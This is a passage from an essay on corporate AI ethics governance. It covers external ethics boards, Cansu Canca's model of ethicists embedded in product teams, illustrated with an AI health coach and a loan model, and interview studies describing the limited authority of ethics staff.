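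Unlike ATEAC, the Northeastern board doesn't belong to any of the companies it advises, so no client can abolish it because of bad press. But clients can ignore its advice, which was also ATEAC's central weakness. Kompella said that, to be effective, a board like this must be able to change how a company designs and deploys a product that breaches responsible AI principles. The Northeastern board can do this only by persuading the client.

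The board's one possible means of pressure is publicity. Baeza-Yates said it might publicise its recommendations if a client's technology was risky. The bank would then have to explain to its customers why it had launched the model against expert advice. This could be a real deterrent, but exposing a client would make some companies warier of the board. Nigel Duffy, a former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, told TechTarget that some would avoid an outside board anyway because questions of bias are so sensitive.

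The fee adds to this problem because a practice that wants repeat business has a reason to be gentle with its clients. The institute calls its guidance "conflict-free", and the chairs' right to refuse work does reduce some conflicts. Paying a fee as one of many clients also gives a company less influence than Google would have had over its own council. But clients come voluntarily, so the board is most likely to see companies that already worry about ethics, and the bank that most needs an outsider to say no will probably never send a request.

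People affected by a product have no obvious way to bring a case. Duffy thought that connecting companies with those communities could be one of the board's most important roles, and noted that the board was essentially an academic group. After ATEAC, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had suggested to MIT Technology Review that Google pay members of affected communities to review its products. A rejected loan applicant might notice things about the bank's model that a team of professors would miss.

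The board still seems to exist. In June 2026, the Institute for Experiential AI was offering the board's advice on its web page. The page describes no case that the board has handled, and the institute does not appear to have published one, so it isn't clear how much work, if any, the board has done.

Client confidentiality may explain the silence. But Canca said at the launch that the board would contribute to "the progress of the practice", and other companies can't learn from advice they never see. Axon's board published two reports, and even ATEAC was supposed to produce one. Northeastern could remove the client's name and publish the question, the advice and what the client changed as a result.

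## What would ethicists in product teams do, and does it work?

A board that waits for questions usually hears about a product late. Canca would rather change how developers work. In the 2019 Forbes article that presents AI Ethics Lab's model, she asks companies to train developers to notice ethical problems, put ethicists on project teams, and set company policy on recurring questions.

Her running example is an AI health coach. It collects the user's health information around the clock from wearable devices, social media and a home assistant. It also asks about the user's preferences, goals and weaknesses. It uses all this to advise the user on how to live healthily, and sends an alert when something looks wrong.

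### The health coach, from training to company policy

Canca starts with training developers, whom she calls "first responders", because they are in the best position to see a problem while it is still small. A trained developer would realise that insurers and employers might want the coach's data and may not act in the user's interests. They would also notice that a program with information about someone's weaknesses could manipulate that person, and that unbalanced training data could lead to more errors for women or some racial groups. Canca thinks mathematically minded people can learn ethical reasoning through tools they already use, such as logic.

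Canca doesn't expect developers to solve every problem they flag, since they aren't experts in ethics. An ethicist would join the team and work on problems as they come up, from the first research to later product updates. For the health coach, the ethicist would help decide how to ask for consent and how to balance a user's preferences against public health. The team must also decide how far the coach may "nudge" users, or steer their choices without forbidding any. Many users want to exercise but never get round to it, so a coach that didn't nudge would be little use to them.

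Canca told Northeastern University in 2024 that under "ethics by design" a team makes a value judgement and then has to "turn it into a design action". Suppose the health coach team decides that the coach may exploit a weakness only in ways the user has agreed to, and the coach has learned that one user overeats when lonely. The developers could let users choose which kinds of prompt they receive, attach a reason to each prompt, and block messages timed for lonely evenings unless the user has asked for that timing. Developers can build and test these features, but they can't do that with an instruction as general as "respect autonomy".

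Company policy covers questions that a project team shouldn't settle alone. Canca's examples are whether and on what terms to work with the military and the police, and whether to release something people could use to do harm. The makers of the health coach would have to decide whether to sell it to "aggressive businesses or oppressive governments", which could use the data against users. The company's ethics team would set the policy, and Canca wants that team to include people from other departments as well as ethicists. Such questions may have several acceptable answers, so the policy also stops one team from accepting a customer that another has refused.

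The design and the sales policy affect each other more than Canca's article shows. If the coach keeps all its data on the user's phone, an oppressive government that buys the product gets much less data than it would from a central database. A team that chooses the database for convenience makes the sales policy far more important, perhaps without noticing.

### Does a philosophical question need a philosopher?

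Companies often show Canca a model they plan to use and ask, "Is this fair?" The company first has to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness, and she thinks choosing and defending one is work for philosophy.

The bank would face this choice even if its loan model predicted perfectly who will repay. Suppose 60 of every 100 men would repay, and 45 of every 100 women. If the bank lends to exactly those people, everyone who would repay gets a loan, which is fair by one reasonable definition. But men get loans more often than women, which is unfair by another definition. To approve 50 men and 50 women, the bank would have to turn away ten men who would have repaid and lend to five women who would default.

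A statistician can prove that these definitions conflict, but the bank can't use the proof to choose between them. Canca told the World Economic Forum in 2023 that moral and political philosophy provides the theories of fairness and ways to judge which one fits a given context. A philosopher might ask whether a loan helps someone who can't repay it, or what the bank owes to people whose incomes are low because of past discrimination. Engineers face a similar problem when they test for fairness. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) includes an interview with an ethics worker who described recommending software that tests a model for fairness. The engineers wanted to know what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

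Canca concludes that answering these questions in practice requires experts in ethics as well as experts in AI. Her argument doesn't support a claim this strong. Judges and legislators decide what counts as discrimination without a philosopher's help, and the law may leave the bank little choice. Philosophers also have no special authority to choose for everyone else. Their training makes them better at spotting a weak argument for equal approval rates, but they still disagree with each other about equality. So the team needs somebody who can reason carefully about values, and a philosopher is a good candidate but not the only one. Canca's own model tries to teach developers some of this skill.

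The people a product affects also know things that neither the philosopher nor the developers do. Someone who has recovered from an eating disorder may see at once that a daily calorie reminder is dangerous. Canca's 2019 article does not include such people on the team, and professionals may be poor substitutes for them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. One of these studies found that the American public gave higher priority to transparency, accountability and privacy than practitioners did.

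Experience isn't enough either. A user with diabetes may depend on the same reminder that harms somebody else, and the team can't learn from either person's experience how to weigh the benefit against the harm. The team needs both kinds of knowledge. Canca already relies on experience when she teaches. She told the World Economic Forum that it helps a lot if one of the practitioners first describes an AI system that went wrong. By the same reasoning, she should want patients to talk to the health coach team.

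### Months with the same team

Tigard (2025), a colleague at the practice Canca directs, gives a fuller account of the job in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*. The paper draws on a workshop about embedded ethicists that the practice held in June 2025. The ethicists Tigard describes work with a system's developers and users, often for months, and fit their advice to the product instead of using a standard checklist.

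Tigard worries about leaving ethics to a specialist. One workshop participant said this lets everyone else think they needn't know about ethics "because that's your job". Tigard wants developers to become sensitive to ethical problems themselves, so a successful ethicist would leave a team that needed less help. Canca also trains developers, but puts more weight on the expert's analysis.

Tigard also criticises companies that pay for outside expertise, receive recommendations and move on. The board Canca co-chairs serves its clients in much the same way. Although Tigard promises companies a competitive advantage, the article describes no product that an embedded ethicist changed. An example would have helped, especially from a practice that sells this kind of work.

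Some employers hire an ethicist before they know what the job is. In Berkeley Lab's *from lab to lifeworld video transcript*, a speaker recalls that on their first day at Google, the head of machine learning said she knew the company needed ethicists but didn't know what they did. She told the newcomer to spend six or twelve months trying as many projects as possible, after which they would write the job description together based on what had worked. This is a sensible way to define a new job, but it depends heavily on one manager's patience.

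### What ethics staff told researchers

Two interview studies describe what happened to ethics staff in the early 2020s. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks and other events in the field. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 professionals, mostly engineers, product managers or researchers, from eight companies between February and July 2023. The studies are therefore better evidence about the position of ethics staff inside a company than about the value of philosophy.

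The interviews support Canca on timing. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said their work went well when they joined a project at the idea stage, but that teams often came to them after training the model and then scrambled to fix it before launch. One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had adapted by mainly suggesting changes a team could still make at the end, and spent little time on bigger remedies such as collecting new data. The bank's loan model may need better records, but an ethicist who always arrives late will learn not to ask for them.

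Ethics staff also had little authority. Product managers controlled the time and the money, so the staff had to persuade them. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. A director at another large company had never consulted its fairness team, and said fairness issues rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

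The closest thing to a test of Canca's model is one applied scientist's experience, reported in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues. The scientist's ethics team had been trying "deep-dive embedded engagements" with product teams, but joined each project at a different stage and with different access to information. Before one major launch, the scientist heard that the product would ship in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." On a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs that people might misuse. The product team thought the feature would sell and kept it, but accepted more cautious settings elsewhere.

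So embedding did change a product, though not the feature that mattered most to the people selling it. This frustrated the scientist, who still thought product managers should have the final say because a model also has to be useful and affordable. That is a fair defence of letting managers make ordinary trade-offs, but it is much weaker when the people harmed are not the customers who benefit.

Speaking up could also be risky. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had started the ethics work at a company but left because he would have had to tell teams to cancel launches, with nothing to protect him if they objected. Others said that colleagues from marginalised groups felt more pressure to raise problems and ran a greater risk when they did. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

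More recent research is somewhat more encouraging. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers research up to August 2025, report that before 2023 the work often fell to individual enthusiasts, while later studies describe dedicated jobs, including AI ethics specialists. Some teams now look for bias while they are still deciding what to build. But practitioners still lack training, and support from their companies is uneven. In finance, human resources and healthcare, a few studies found that companies made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

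Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have some interest in reporting progress, although they also report plenty of problems. A bigger limitation is that 106 of the 161 studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so researchers know a good deal about what ethics staff think of their jobs but very little about whether their work improves products.

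### An ethicist with an employer

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's Ethical AI research team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models, which now run chatbots. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Google fired Mitchell early in 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct.

Both were computer scientists doing research, so their cases don't show how a product team would treat a philosopher. They do show how much an internal critic depends on the company, which can stop the criticism by ending the critic's employment. Many of those who spoke to Ali and colleagues mentioned Gebru as evidence of the risk they ran. A consultant with several clients depends less on any one of them, but also sees less of what goes on inside the company.

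A company can also cut a whole team without any dispute. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before or after taking part. At one company, a volunteer informally continued some of the work of a laid-off senior ethics employee. In early 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product teams apply the company's AI principles in their designs, but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which set the rules. Canca would presumably have made the opposite choice. Later that year Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members into generative AI. This left nobody to look across the whole company, though it might look like embedding on an organisation chart.

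Some leading AI developers employ philosophers. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, leads work on the character and values of Anthropic's Claude models, and the political philosopher Iason Gabriel is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Askell's job is close to what Canca means by ethics by design, because her judgements shape how the model behaves. But a philosopher with a great deal of influence over a model's behaviour can still have no say in whether the company releases it or sells it to an army.

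### Investors, regulators and slow universities

Canca hopes that investors, who can move faster than regulators, will push companies to do better. She worked on the World Economic Forum's Responsible AI Playbook for Investors. But Ali and colleagues found that company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and that those dates were the main reason teams had no time for ethics. Investors will probably help most where an unfair product would also lose them money.

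When the World Economic Forum asked in 2023 whether AI needed government rules or better practice by each company, Canca said "Both". She compared it to medicine, where the law sets boundaries and doctors use medical ethics for daily decisions the law doesn't settle. She also said that companies respond to public reaction, so people need to know less about killer robots than about ordinary dangers, such as a faulty risk score that keeps a patient from getting treatment.

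Ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues found that a legal requirement was the most effective way to change what a product team did. One said that a single lawyer who called something a requirement could "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Another, who worked on fairness, said that without a legal risk, there was virtually no way to make a change that seriously hurt the product.

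But several people complained that legal compliance had taken over their team's goals and left too little room for explaining systems or giving users more control. Canca wants ethicists for these grey areas. The bank's ethicist might get the approval rates checked because a discrimination lawsuit would be expensive, and then have no time left to ask whether applicants understand why the bank refused them.

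Universities are an awkward case for Canca's view that what organizations lack is expertise. In the summary of her May 2026 keynote on AI Ethics Lab's *AIxEd Leadership Summit* page, Canca says universities have been "remarkably slow" to adopt meaningful responsible AI practices despite their deep expertise. They employ more ethicists than almost any company does. She could reply that these ethicists work in philosophy departments, far from the staff who buy and install the software, and that distance is also her complaint about ethics boards. This is probably part of the explanation, but someone with authority still has to involve the ethicists, and Canca's keynote accordingly proposed governance models.

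### Who can stop the health coach?

In her 2019 article, Canca doesn't say that anyone could stop a project. Developers flag problems, ethicists analyse them, and the ethics team's policies "help guide" the project teams and leadership. This is consistent with her objection to boards that block research without allowing an appeal. She also told the World Economic Forum that philosophers have to show they can work efficiently and without creating "a roadblock", though she accepted that their work would cost something.

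This suits most ethical questions, which call for a better design rather than a cancelled product. But suppose tests show that the health coach changes people's habits only when it manipulates them. The ethicist advises the company to drop the coach, but the product manager has already promised a launch date. As Canca describes the model, the ethicist can only keep arguing.

Company policy is the natural place to fix this. The makers of the coach could decide in advance not to sell products that depend on manipulation, name an executive outside the project to enforce the rule, and let the ethicist go straight to that person. A small minority of the people Ali and colleagues spoke to described something similar. Their companies assessed each product at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". They usually liked the arrangement. Assessing products at the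 start also avoids the late reviews Canca complains about, but requiring a committee's approval brings back the approvals her model was supposed to replace.

A company would still have to be willing to enforce the rule. The applied scientist who heard that the findings didn't matter worked at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.
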